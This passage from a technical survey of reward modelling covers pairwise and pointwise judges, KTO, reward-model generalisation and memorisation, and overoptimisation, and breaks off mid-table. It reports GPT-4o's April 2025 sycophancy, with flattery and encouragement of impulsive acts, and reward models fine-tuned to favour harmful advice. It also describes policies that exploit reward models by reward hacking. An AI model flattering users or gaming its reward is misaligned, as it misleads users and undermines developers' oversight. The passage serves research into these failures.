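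Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, found that direct comparison has a weakness too. They recorded which of two answers a judge preferred, then had a language model rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The rewrites reversed about 35% of preferences when the judge saw both answers, but only 9% when it scored them separately. In another test, both answers followed the formatting instructions equally well, so a tie was correct. Judges who scored the answers separately gave them identical scores in 85% to 93% of cases, but judges declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of direct comparisons.

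These results are compatible. Seeing both answers magnifies small differences between them, which helps when the difference is real and relevant, as it often was in *MENLO*, and hurts when the difference is only in tone. A judge can also be robust because it is insensitive, since one that gives most answers the same score will seldom reverse its preference. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found the same magnification when it repeated comparisons. Two OpenAI models scored the competing answers only 0.19 and 0.36 points apart on average on a 10-point scale, but still picked winners when they had to choose. On many questions with almost no score gap, the winner changed from one run to the next.

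A model trained in one format can also work in the other. *PaTaRM* (2025) describes a generative reward model trained only to score single answers. When given pairs without further training, its 14-billion-parameter version scored 89.7 on RewardBench, higher than all the specialised pairwise models in the comparison.

Accuracy doesn't show which reward model is better for training a policy. The largest reported gain in policy training comes from Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a Bradley-Terry model and a general preference model on the same preference data, then used each to train the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They tested the resulting policies on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 Turbo judges a policy's answers against its own. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers. The table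 combines their results with those they took from Zhang and colleagues, all for 8-billion-parameter reward models.

| Training method | Preference model | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play (SPPO) | Bradley-Terry | 40.9% | 42.6% | 1,948 |
| Self-play (SPPO) | General | 41.6% | 39.5% | 2,385 |
| General preference optimisation (GPO) | Bradley-Terry | 38.6% | 40.4% | 1,969 |
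| General preference optimisation (GPO) | General | 41.5% | 39.0% | 3,249 |
| Online reinforcement learning (GRPO) | Bradley-Terry | 40.5% | 41.9% | 1,893 |
| Online reinforcement learning (GPRL) | General | 48.3% | 56.5% | 1,600 |

In the last two rows, the general model is ahead by 14.6 points after the length correction. Replacing the Bradley-Terry model with a general one was not enough to produce this lead, because in the rows above, under self-play and GPO, the general model raised the plain win rate but made answers longer and lowered the length-controlled rate. GPRL also changes how the preferences become a reward. It compares each of eight sampled answers with the other seven on three separate dimensions, rescales each dimension so that none can dominate, and adjusts the weights if differences between answers start to concentrate on one dimension. These steps probably account for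 much of the gain.

*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) reports that rewards from a language model comparing several answers at once work better than rewards from a conventional reward model, both on mathematics and on following instructions. But a similar difficulty arises, because the language model also reasons in writing before it decides. The benefit may come from that reasoning rather than from seeing the other answers.

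Some developers use both kinds of model. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on chatbot characters in a commercial product, describes a pointwise and a joint model that start from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The pointwise model supplies the reward during training. Both models then estimate how often the new policy beats the old one. If only the pointwise model shows an improvement, the policy may have exploited that model.

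### The input and the loss are separate choices

A reward model that reads one answer at a time can still learn from pairs, as the Bradley-Terry model does. If people have rated answers numerically, developers can instead train the same network to predict each rating. Studies comparing the two methods disagree about which works better. In *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (2026), an image generator produced better textures and fewer artefacts when its reward model was trained on absolute scores rather than pairs, though the evidence is a set of sample images. In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026), models that grade individual steps of reasoning gave high scores to fewer wrong steps when trained on pairs of steps than when trained on the same steps one by one.

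Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, explain mathematically how both outcomes can occur. They assume that several answers to each prompt have numerical ratings, and that the expected rating is

r(x, y) = f(x, y) + b(x)

Here f is the part the network can learn, and b(x) is a disturbance that affects the ratings of all answers to a prompt equally. For example, raters might mark all answers to medical questions harshly. Value regression fits the ratings directly. Value difference regression fits the difference between the ratings of two answers to the same prompt, which removes b(x), just as a prompt-only term drops out of a Bradley-Terry fit.

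In both cases the finished model scores answers one at a time. Lee and colleagues measure how accurately it recovers the gaps between answers to the same prompt.

When the network can represent only a finite set of functions, their bounds on the squared error are, leaving out constants and a factor that depends on the size of the set:

- value regression: ε + (F² + F·R)/Nₓ + σ²/N
- value difference regression: F²/Nₓ + (F·R + σ²)/N

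Nₓ is the number of prompts, N the total number of ratings, R the largest possible rating, F the largest score in the set and σ² the noise in the ratings. The term ε is the best available function's error in predicting the ratings themselves, including b(x). Differencing removes this error, which more data would not reduce. Differencing also divides the F·R term by the number of ratings instead of the number of prompts, which helps when each prompt has many rated answers.

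For linear models, differencing can do more harm than good. Suppose the only feature is length. Answers to the same prompt typically differ from their average by 50 words, but across all prompts answers typically differ from the overall average by 250. Value regression uses all of this variation to estimate the value of each extra word, while differencing uses only the variation within prompts. With the same noise and no disturbance, the differenced estimate has at least 25 times the variance. If raters are more generous on prompts that call for long answers, however, value regression counts some of that generosity as a benefit of length, and more ratings won't correct the error. Lee and colleagues conclude that neither method is always better for linear models, and their experiments on synthetic data and language-model tasks show the same trade-off.

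These results assume numerical ratings, and a person's choice between two answers contains less information than the difference between two ratings. They also assume that a model is evaluated by its choices among answers to one prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's experiments showed that a developer who pools answers from many prompts may need the overall level of the ratings, which is lost when one rating is subtracted from another.

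### When the data contain only one side

Many products show the user only one answer at a time. The data may then include only the answers people approved, not the ones they rejected. Calculating the log-ratio score, log(p₊/p₋), requires an answer's share among winners (p₊) and among losers (p₋), but approved answers provide only p₊.

Suppose a type of answer makes up 30% of liked answers. It scores log 3, or +1.10, if it makes up 10% of disliked answers, and log 0.5, or −0.69, if it makes up 60% of them. The liked answers are the same in both cases, so no number of liked answers alone can determine even the sign of the score. A model fine-tuned on liked answers learns to give this type 30% of the time, which reflects both how common it was and how good it was.

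A record of every answer shown, liked or not, would help. Dividing an answer type's share of liked answers by its share of all answers shown gives its relative approval rate, but only if every satisfied user is equally likely to register approval. That assumption fails for the copy button, so Wang and colleagues had to estimate how inclined users were to act.

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons supply the missing side. Suppose users give 9,000 thumbs up and 1,000 thumbs down. The type in the example then has 2,700 thumbs up. With 100 thumbs down its approval rate is 96%, and with 600 it is 82%. The second figure earns a negative score even though most users liked the answers, because the overall rate is 90%. A classifier trained to predict the button recovers this score plus a constant:

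log( thumbs up / thumbs down for this type ) = log(p₊/p₋) + log( 9,000 / 1,000 )

The constant is the same for every answer, so it doesn't affect their order, but other distortions do. The people who click are a small, self-selected group. The odds of satisfaction in the data equal the true odds multiplied by the ratio of satisfied users' click rate to dissatisfied users' click rate. If this ratio were the same for all answers, it would only add another constant. But if flattery makes satisfied users twice as likely to click and doesn't affect dissatisfied users, flattering answers gain log 2, or 0.69 points, without satisfying anyone more.

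The prompt's difficulty and the user's mood also affect ratings. They cancel in a comparison of two answers to the same prompt. But a single thumbs down may mean that the answer was bad or that the user disliked hearing the truth about a tax bill. This is the disturbance b(x) again, and one rated answer per prompt gives us no way to cancel it.

### Kahneman-Tversky Optimization

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method that Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains a policy directly on such labels, without a separate reward model. The name refers to Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. Like Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), KTO uses the log ratio between the policy and the reference policy as an implicit reward:

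ρ(x, y) = log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

DPO compares the ρ of two answers. KTO compares the ρ of one answer with a reference point z, an estimate of the KL divergence between the two policies:

- value of a liked answer = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(ρ − z)))
- value of a disliked answer = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(z − ρ)))

Training maximises the average value, so it pushes ρ above z for liked answers and below z for disliked ones. Developers can weight the two groups differently when one is much larger than the other. The curve is steepest near z and flattens on both sides, so an answer whose label strongly contradicts the policy has little influence. This protects against mistaken clicks, but the policy may also learn little from a correct label on a difficult case.

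KTO therefore needs no pairs, but it has to assume that one boundary between good and bad answers works across many prompts. In DPO, the term β log Z(x) cancels because it depends only on the prompt, which both answers share. It can't cancel when there is only one answer, so KTO leaves it out and uses z as the boundary. In practice, z is a single estimate for a whole batch of prompts. If users reject nearly every answer about taxes, KTO lowers the probability of the good tax answers along with the bad ones.

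Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO matched or exceeded DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. In many of their experiments, they made the single labels by splitting existing pairs, marking each winner as liked and each loser as disliked. Those labels came from people who had seen both answers, and the labels are less noisy than thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from a live product.

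A simulation study outside language supports the same conclusion, with the same limitation. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, trained agents on ten control tasks, mostly simulated robots and driving, and found that rewards learned from single ratings were competitive with those learned from comparisons. But they calculated the ratings from the true reward on one fixed scale, adding random noise in some tests, whereas real users don't share a scale.

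### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training of GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and had to withdraw the update within days. It released the update over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. The new version was markedly sycophantic, flattering users, endorsing their doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable and changed the model's standing instructions as a stopgap. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

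OpenAI published two explanations of GPT‑4o's sycophancy. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, from 29 April, attributed this to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It mentioned thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the signals used to shape the model, but did not single them out as the cause.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) was more specific. The model update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory of past conversations, fresher data and an additional reward signal based on thumbs data. OpenAI believed that together these changes weakened the influence of its main reward signal, and that this signal had previously kept sycophancy down. It added that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, which probably amplified the shift. It also said that memory made sycophancy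 worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect.

OpenAI called this an "early assessment" and did not say how much each change contributed to the harm. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. Neither account reports a test of the combined update without the thumbs signal, the signal's weight, or how OpenAI turned clicks into a reward. The harm could have come mainly from biased clicks, from the reduced weight of the older signal, or from an interaction with memory. So the episode is good evidence that a mixture of rewards including thumbs data can produce a sycophantic policy, but weaker evidence that thumbs data alone would.

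It is also unclear whether showing users two answers would have prevented the sycophancy. OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users before release, and they seemed to like it. Such tests use measures including thumbs ratings, usage and preferences in side-by-side comparisons. OpenAI's automated evaluations of behaviour also looked good, but none of those used in release decisions measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, and later called that the wrong decision.

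## How well do reward models judge unfamiliar answers?

An answer can be unfamiliar to a reward model because the prompt is new, or because it comes from a language model whose writing was absent from the training comparisons. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, measured the two effects separately. They used UltraFeedback, where each prompt has four answers from a pool of 17 language models, and trained reward models on two of the answers to each of 51,200 prompts. They then tested the models on four sets:

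- the other two answers to the same prompts
- new prompts, answered by models from the same pool
- the same prompts, answered by four new models
- new prompts, answered by the four new models

Hong and colleagues took the correct order from ArmoRM, another reward model, so the results measure agreement with ArmoRM and only indirectly with people. They report accuracy for the first set and Kendall's τ for the others. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Without ties, accuracy equals (1 + τ)/2, and the table uses this formula to put all four results on one scale.

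| Reward model | Same prompts, same pool | New prompts | New answering models | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 81.3% | 80.8% | 75.6% | 75.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B with penalty | 81.3% | 81.0% | 76.2% | 76.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 84.8% | 84.0% | 81.0% | 80.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B with penalty | 84.9% | 85.1% | 82.0% | 81.5% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 85.0% | 85.3% | 79.6% | 79.4% |
| Qwen2.5 3B with penalty | 85.4% | 86.0% | 80.0% | 80.5% |

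The ordinary reward models' accuracy changed by less than one point on new prompts, but fell by about four to six points on answers from new models. Part of that drop may reflect harder comparisons rather than unfamiliarity. The original answers came from models ranging from GPT-4 to much weaker ones such as Alpaca 7B, whereas the four new models are all small chat models, so their answers may be closer in quality and harder to rank. The new prompts came from the same collection as the old ones, so they were only a mild test of unfamiliarity.

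The penalty in the table is Hong and colleagues' proposed remedy. A score η · φ(x, y) is the length of η times the length of φ times the cosine of the angle between them. During training the length of η stayed near 1, but the Bradley-Terry loss kept pushing the representations φ of winners and losers apart. Their lengths became widely dispersed and shifted on unfamiliar text, which Hong and colleagues consider the main reason the models generalise poorly. They therefore add a term to the loss for each batch, the group of comparisons that the network processes in one training step:

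loss = Bradley-Terry loss + λ · (average score in the batch)²

The penalty applies to the average score, where a very high score and a very low one can cancel out, so it restrains individual extremes only indirectly. With λ at 0.001, the penalty raised accuracy by about one point when both the prompts and the answering models were new. Hong and colleagues also used the gold reward to check policies during training. The gold reward stopped rising halfway through training with the ordinary reward model but kept rising with the penalised one.

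However, the penalty can lower accuracy on easy comparisons. On RM-Bench, a test that groups pairs by difficulty, raising λ from 0 to 0.01 reduced an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the easy pairs from 88.4% to 81.9%. Its accuracy on the hard pairs, where the differences are subtle, rose from 47.8% to 55.7%, and its overall accuracy barely changed.

### Explicit and implicit reward models

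The log ratio that DPO uses in place of a score can also rank new answers. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared this implicit reward with an ordinary, explicit reward model. They trained both kinds on each of three preference datasets, using three base models, and tested them on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on five other datasets.

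Lin and colleagues compared an explicit reward model with an implicit reward. On familiar data, the explicit model was more accurate in 52% of the experiments, so neither had an advantage. On unfamiliar data, the explicit model was more accurate in 95% of the experiments, and the implicit reward's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at worst. The implicit reward also did worse when the researchers changed only the prompts, from Reddit posts to news articles, and when they changed only the answers, to ones written by Llama 3 models.

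One possible reason is that the implicit reward adds up log ratios over every token, so its quality depends on how well the policy models text in general, whereas an explicit reward model only has to separate better answers from worse ones. The explicit model also produced a better policy when Lin and colleagues used each kind to label new answers for two further rounds of DPO. The length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 was 13.9% with the explicit model and 11.1% with the implicit one.

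### Ranking answers without using the prompt

Accuracy may drop so little on new prompts because the reward model barely uses the prompt, which would be a less reassuring explanation.

Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, split the score gap between two answers into two parts:

r(x, A) − r(x, B) = Δ₁(A, B) + Δ₂(x, A, B)

The prompt-free gap Δ₁ measures how strongly the model would favour one answer over the other without knowing the prompt, and the prompt-related gap Δ₂ is what knowing the prompt adds. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on their sum. Suppose a prompt asks for a technical explanation, and people prefer a long technical answer A to a short plain answer B. A total gap of 3 in A's favour gives a loss of 0.05, whether Δ₁ is 0.2 or 2.8. If the prompt instead asks for an explanation that a child could follow, B should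 win. But if Δ₁ is 2.8, Δ₂ must fall below −2.8 for the model to prefer B, and the original comparison did not train it to do so.

Ordinary preference data rarely expose this problem, because each answer normally appears under only one prompt. A flexible enough network could fit nearly every comparison by scoring the answer alone. It would also do well on new pairs, as long as people chose between those answers based on qualities they usually like, such as detail or a confident tone.

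Mao and colleagues change the order of training to counter this. Their method prioritises comparisons with a small prompt-free gap, where the network can reduce the loss mainly by using the prompt. They tested it on a dataset in which the longer answer won 80% of the pairs and on another with adversarial prompts, and report that it generalised better than ordinary Bradley-Terry training. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) instead trains a decoder to recover the prompt's intent from an answer, and uses the result as an extra signal for the reward model.

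Most tests of reward models can't show whether a model takes the prompt into account, because one answer in each pair is better by general standards. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) introduces a test in which the best answer depends on the prompt. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four answers that differed in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. The language models then wrote four prompts, each suited to one of the answers. In a task about armed robbery, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation to give teenagers at a community safety workshop.

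A reward model that ignored the prompt would rank the four answers in the same order every time. Each answer is right under exactly one prompt, so this model would get 50% of pairs right and put the right answer first 25% of the time. Among the 24 reward models that Zhou and Li tested, the best results were 70.0% on pairs and 49.3% on the choice among four. The leading models therefore use the prompt, but they still pick the most suitable answer less than half the time. Implicit rewards did worse. A Llama-based model from the Tülu 3 family, trained with DPO, scored 55.4% on pairs and 31.1% on the choice among four, compared with 62.7% and 39.3% for an explicit reward model from the same family.

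The items concern style, and all four answers are meant to be good. Language models did most of the writing and checking, and people inspected a 20% sample. The best model's 30% error rate on these items therefore may not hold for ordinary comparisons.

### What reward models memorise

If a reward model makes little use of the prompt, it must be relying on something else that it learned from the comparisons. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, looked for it by measuring how much each comparison's presence in the training data changes the model's prediction for that same comparison:

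memorisation = P(correct choice | pair in the training data) − P(correct choice | pair held out)

Memorisation is 0.5 if the model gives the right choice a probability of 0.9 after training on a pair and 0.4 when the pair was held out. Estimating this takes many models, so Verhoeven and colleagues trained 25 copies of a reward model based on Llama 3.2 1B, each on a different subset of the data. Each pair was in 20 subsets and held out of the other five. They included or held out all of a person's comparisons together, so that a model could not learn someone's tastes from one comparison and apply them to a held-out one.

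Verhoeven and colleagues did this for two datasets. PRISM has about 57,900 pairs from 1,400 people, with opening answers from 21 language models. The part of COMMUNITY they used has 137,000 pairs from 770 people, and all the answers to any given prompt came from the same model. They labelled the answers for 84 features, including length, politeness, emotion, refusal and flattery, and trained a small network to predict memorisation from these features and from facts about the users and models.

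In PRISM, the strongest predictor of memorisation was which language model had written each answer. The reward models had learned to associate the writing style of certain models with approval, so they had to memorise the cases where a less popular model won. In COMMUNITY, people with no more than a secondary education had an unusually large effect. Nearly all of them came from a second wave of recruitment, and they didn't differ from other users in their English or the topics they discussed. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the reward models were memorising an artefact of how the dataset was assembled.

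Neither artefact helps much in training a policy. When a reward model scores several answers from the same policy, recognising which model wrote them can't help to rank them. A test with answers from many models may therefore overstate how well the reward model will rank answers from a single model.

The reward models also memorised pairs where people strongly preferred one answer, although these should be the easiest to judge from general rules. The Bradley-Terry loss may explain this, because it keeps falling as the score gap grows, even when the order is already right. For example, widening the gap from 2 to 4 lowers the loss from 0.13 to 0.02, and a model can widen it by memorising the pair.

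On unfamiliar pairs, the reward models relied on simple signs of quality, above all length and compliance with the request. Longer answers and compliant answers usually win in these datasets, so a network reduces its loss quickly by learning to favour length and compliance. The exceptions, such as a one-word answer that beat a long one or a refusal that people preferred, then produce large losses, and the network memorises them one by one with further training. It then does well on the training data, but the memorised exceptions don't apply to a new pair, so it favours the longer or more compliant answer even when that answer is worse. A policy trained with such a reward model can exploit the preference for length.

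The estimates are noisy because each pair was held out only five times. The features explained 39% of the variation in memorisation for PRISM and 33% for COMMUNITY, but these are associations and don't establish what happens inside the network. A smaller version of the experiment with a larger Llama model led to the same conclusions.

### Values inherited from the base model

Answers in the training comparisons vary in length and compliance, but some other differences between answers hardly appear there. For those differences, the score must come from something other than the comparisons, probably the language model that developers used to build the reward model.

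In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested ten leading open reward models based on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They used 54 variations of prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", half asking for something good and half for something bad. For each prompt, they had each model score every token in its vocabulary as a complete answer. They then compared the ranks of 263 words that psychologists classify under agency (individual achievement, as in "success" and "ability") or communion (relationships with others, as in "love" and "family").

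Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens included five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma-based models, and 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for the Llama-based models. The difference between the families is medium by the usual statistical standard.

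The same difference was present before any preference training. Agency words ranked higher by probability in Llama, and communion words ranked higher in Gemma, in both the original and instruction-tuned models. Christian and colleagues also treated the gap between the two families' log probabilities as an implicit reward, as in DPO, giving more weight to tokens that at least one model was likely to produce. For the "greatest thing" prompt, "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama model with a Gemma model, so the difference is not limited to one size or version.

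To test how far preference data can remove the gap between reward models built on different base models, Christian and colleagues trained their own from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same comparisons and settings. With 77,000 comparisons from a dataset called Skywork, the gap narrowed for about the first third of training, then levelled off without closing. In runs on 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from another dataset, more data made the gap smaller, but it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to reduce it substantially. Reward models based on Alibaba's Qwen models still differed from both the Llama and Gemma ones after 100,000 comparisons.

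One pair of published reward models still showed a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons. Both use the method from *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024), which keeps the language model's ability to generate text and adds a text-generation loss during preference training. The method substantially improved accuracy on out-of-distribution tests. It may also preserve more of the base model's values, but Christian and colleagues couldn't isolate the effect of the extra loss because they had no matched models trained without it.

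The comparisons may give no reason to score "love" above "freedom" or the reverse, so these differences are not errors in the ordinary sense. But when two reward models trained on identical comparisons disagree, the disagreement cannot come from the people who made the comparisons. The main experiments used single-word answers. Christian and colleagues cite earlier searches for high-scoring longer answers that found similar patterns, but this is only preliminary evidence about full replies.

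### When a narrow preference spreads

A reward model can also overgeneralise from the comparisons it was trained on. Earlier research found that fine-tuning a language model on a narrow kind of harmful content can make it behave badly in unrelated areas, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) looked for this effect in two strong public reward models from the Skywork series, one based on Llama and one on Qwen.

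Puri and Prakash created pairs of sound and harmful advice, matched for length and for how cautiously they were worded, and labelled the harmful answer as the winner. In one pair, a parent asks what to do after a two-year-old's first seizure with a fever. The harmful answer says there is usually no need to rush to the emergency department, while the sound one says a doctor must see the child that day. They fine-tuned each reward model on 1,000 such pairs, either all medical or all financial, then tested it on 799 new pairs from eight domains, including law, careers, sport and home repairs. A different language model wrote the new pairs, so that the writer's style could not reveal which answer was harmful.

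Before fine-tuning, neither reward model scored the harmful answer higher in any pair. After fine-tuning on medical pairs, the Llama-based model scored it higher in 86.0% of pairs from the seven held-out domains, compared with 97.3% after fine-tuning on financial pairs. With medical training, the rate was 55% for relationship advice but 100% for home repairs.

A control model was trained on 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the politer one was labeled as better. It scored the harmful answer higher in 9.5% of all test pairs and 22% of the medical ones, so its preference for harmless answers weakened but did not reverse. This weakening may partly come from the content of the control pairs, because the politer answers were often vaguer and more reassuring, and the harmful test answers were also reassuring.

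Puri and Prakash also trained the underlying language models on the same 1,000 pairs, one version with DPO on both answers and another with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on only the chosen, harmful answers. Because a language model doesn't output a reward score, they counted how often it gave the harmful answer a higher average log probability per token than the other answer.

| Model | Before | After medical pairs | After financial pairs |
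|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-based reward model (held-out domains) | 0% | 86.0% | 97.3% |
| Llama language model, DPO on both answers | 24.8% | 66.8% | 71.2% |
| Llama language model, SFT on chosen answers only | 24.8% | 54.2% | 56.1% |
| Qwen language model, DPO on both answers | 22.5% | 30.0% | 30.9% |
| Qwen language model, SFT on chosen answers only | 22.5% | 46.3% | 47.4% |

The comparison with the reward model is rough, because the language-model figures cover all eight domains and use a different measure, but the gap is large. Training on one side instead of both had no consistent effect. It moved Llama less than DPO did and moved Qwen more. Only the one-sided training changed what the language models wrote. After it, between 1.2% and 8% of their answers to open-ended questions were misaligned, compared with none of 800 after DPO.

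Training changed the reward models' representations in two stages. First, the average angle between the representations of sound and harmful answers at the last token, where the network computes the score, shrank from 27.6 degrees to about 3.5. In the politeness control, it shrank to about 4 degrees. The score gap also shrank. The original Llama-based model scored sound answers 37 points higher on average, and the control scored them only 3 points higher. In the models that learned from harmful pairs, the representations then rotated a few more degrees, which brought harmful answers slightly closer than sound ones to the direction that earns a high score. After ten of 63 training steps, the gap had already shrunk, but sound answers still scored higher.

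Even harmless fine-tuning on a narrow topic can remove most of a reward model's margin against harmful advice, while the model still ranks most pairs correctly. This matters for policy training with a KL penalty, which depends on the size of the margin as well as its sign.

The reward models mostly kept their original preferences on questions far from practical advice, such as what a model would do as ruler of the world. Across eight open-ended questions, the Llama-based model scored the harmful answer higher in 17% of pairs after medical training and 37% after financial training. Its accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark, fell from 96.3% to 85.3% after medical training and to 89.8% after financial training. It may have learned to favour plausible bad advice more than harm in general. Both reward models came from the same developer, nearly every result rests on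 a single training run, and Puri and Prakash did not train a policy on an inverted reward model.

A thousand comparisons were enough to reverse a preference here, whereas reducing the difference between Llama and Gemma took roughly a hundred thousand. The most likely reason is that the thousand were more directly relevant to the preference being tested. Every harmful pair pushed the score in the same direction on the tested quality, while ordinary preference data seldom compares freedom with love. The number of comparisons relevant to a question probably matters more than the size of the dataset.

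### Evidence of useful generalisation

Before Puri and Prakash modified them, the reward models in their experiment ranked sound advice above harmful advice in all 799 newly written pairs, which is good evidence for reward models. The Skywork models were trained on 26 million comparisons, which may well have included similar advice, but they could not have memorised these answers. In Hong and colleagues' hardest test, which used new prompts and new answering models, the larger reward models still agreed with ArmoRM on about 80% of pairs. In Pukdee and colleagues' tests, models trained on other datasets were only moderately less accurate on UltraFeedback than the model trained on it.

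Developers also rely on this generalisation. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training language models, used the off-the-shelf Qwen-based Skywork model to score every answer in the RLHF stage of a released model. This reward model had the highest pairwise accuracy in Zhou and Li's test. The prompts came from HH-RLHF, but the training did not use that dataset's human labels.

The choice of prompts mattered a great deal. When the developers tried prompts from HelpSteer3, which covers more diverse tasks, the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. They also ruled out prompts with complex instructions and prompts for agents, because the reward model's scores did not reliably reflect whether an answer met all the constraints. They added a length penalty in the final run.

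In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on NVIDIA's reasoning models, prompts unlike those in the reward model's training data often made RLHF unstable or caused it to collapse. This doesn't contradict Hong and colleagues, whose new prompts came from the same collection as the old ones. Larger reward models, such as one with 72 billion parameters, handled unfamiliar answers from the policy better. NVIDIA nevertheless restricted RLHF to prompts from the reward model's preference data and excluded mathematics and competitive programming, where automatic checks are more reliable. In an early experiment, including the mathematics prompts had lowered the score on AIME 2025, a test based on a mathematics competition, by 2%. Restricting the prompts keeps the questions familiar, but the policy's answers still change as training proceeds.

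## What happens when a policy is trained to raise the score?

When training pushes a policy towards higher scores, its answers usually improve at first and then get worse. Stiennon and colleagues showed this with human judges in 2020. They trained summarising policies against an early version of their reward model, varying the KL penalty so that some policies moved much further from the reference policy than others. Labellers compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With further optimisation, the labellers' ratings fell below the reward model's predictions, and eventually the two were negatively correlated.

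One policy reached a KL divergence of 250 nats from the reference policy. Its summary of a post by a man who wanted to learn gymnastics began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and ended in swearing. Its summaries of posts about a broken fridge and a job search contained the same misspelt "stubbornly postponees". The reward model scored this style highly, although people would rarely have seen anything like it in the comparisons. The final policies that Stiennon and colleagues used stayed much closer to the reference policy, at 18 nats for the smaller and 14 for the larger.

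Rewards that aren't learned can fail in this way too. Stiennon and colleagues also drew up to 2,048 summaries of each post and kept the one with the best ROUGE score, a standard measure of word overlap with a reference summary. Quality peaked sooner than it did with the reward models, and at a much lower level. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes the same pattern in ordinary training runs, where the training reward keeps climbing while other evaluations peak and then decline.

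### A reward model in place of people

Mapping the whole curve takes far more ratings than most researchers can afford to collect from people. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the preferred one. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimised policies against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

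The table shows the results of best-of-n sampling on one prompt, the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The proxy had 12 million parameters.

| Answers drawn (n) | Answer with the highest proxy reward | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A rambling passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something used for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
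| 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

At n = 10 the proxy picked the right answer, but at larger n it picked wrong answers that it scored higher. Results for a single prompt are erratic, and the smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many prompts. The gold model also made a mistake in the last row, where it scored the pothole above the sponge. This kind of experiment can't detect such mistakes, or errors that the gold model and the proxy share, because it measures only how far a proxy departs from the model that labelled its data. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that it also leaves out any mismatch between people's labels and what they really want.

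### Where the curves peak

Gao and colleagues describe their results in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence follows from n alone. Let u be the share of the reference policy's answers that score below a given answer. A single random answer has a u that is uniform between 0 and 1, while the best of n has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. If ties are rare, the KL divergence is therefore

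KL = ∫₀¹ n·uⁿ⁻¹ log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) du = log n − (n − 1)/n

Best-of-8 costs 1.2 nats, best-of-1,000 costs 5.9 and best-of-60,000 costs 10.0.

Two simple formulas fitted the gold reward well:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

R is the average gain in gold reward over the initial policy, in standard deviations of the gold score. Roughly, a measures how fast the gold reward rises at first, and b measures how strongly further optimisation counteracts that rise. Gao and colleagues fitted these constants separately for each method and each proxy. They call them α and β, renamed here to avoid confusion with the penalty weight β.

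The gold reward peaks where the derivative of R is zero. For best-of-n, this means a − 2b·d = 0, so d = a/(2b). For reinforcement learning, it means a − b·log d − b = 0, so d = exp(a/b − 1). Substituting these values into the formulas gives the height of each peak.

| Method | d at the peak | Gain at the peak | d at which the gain is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
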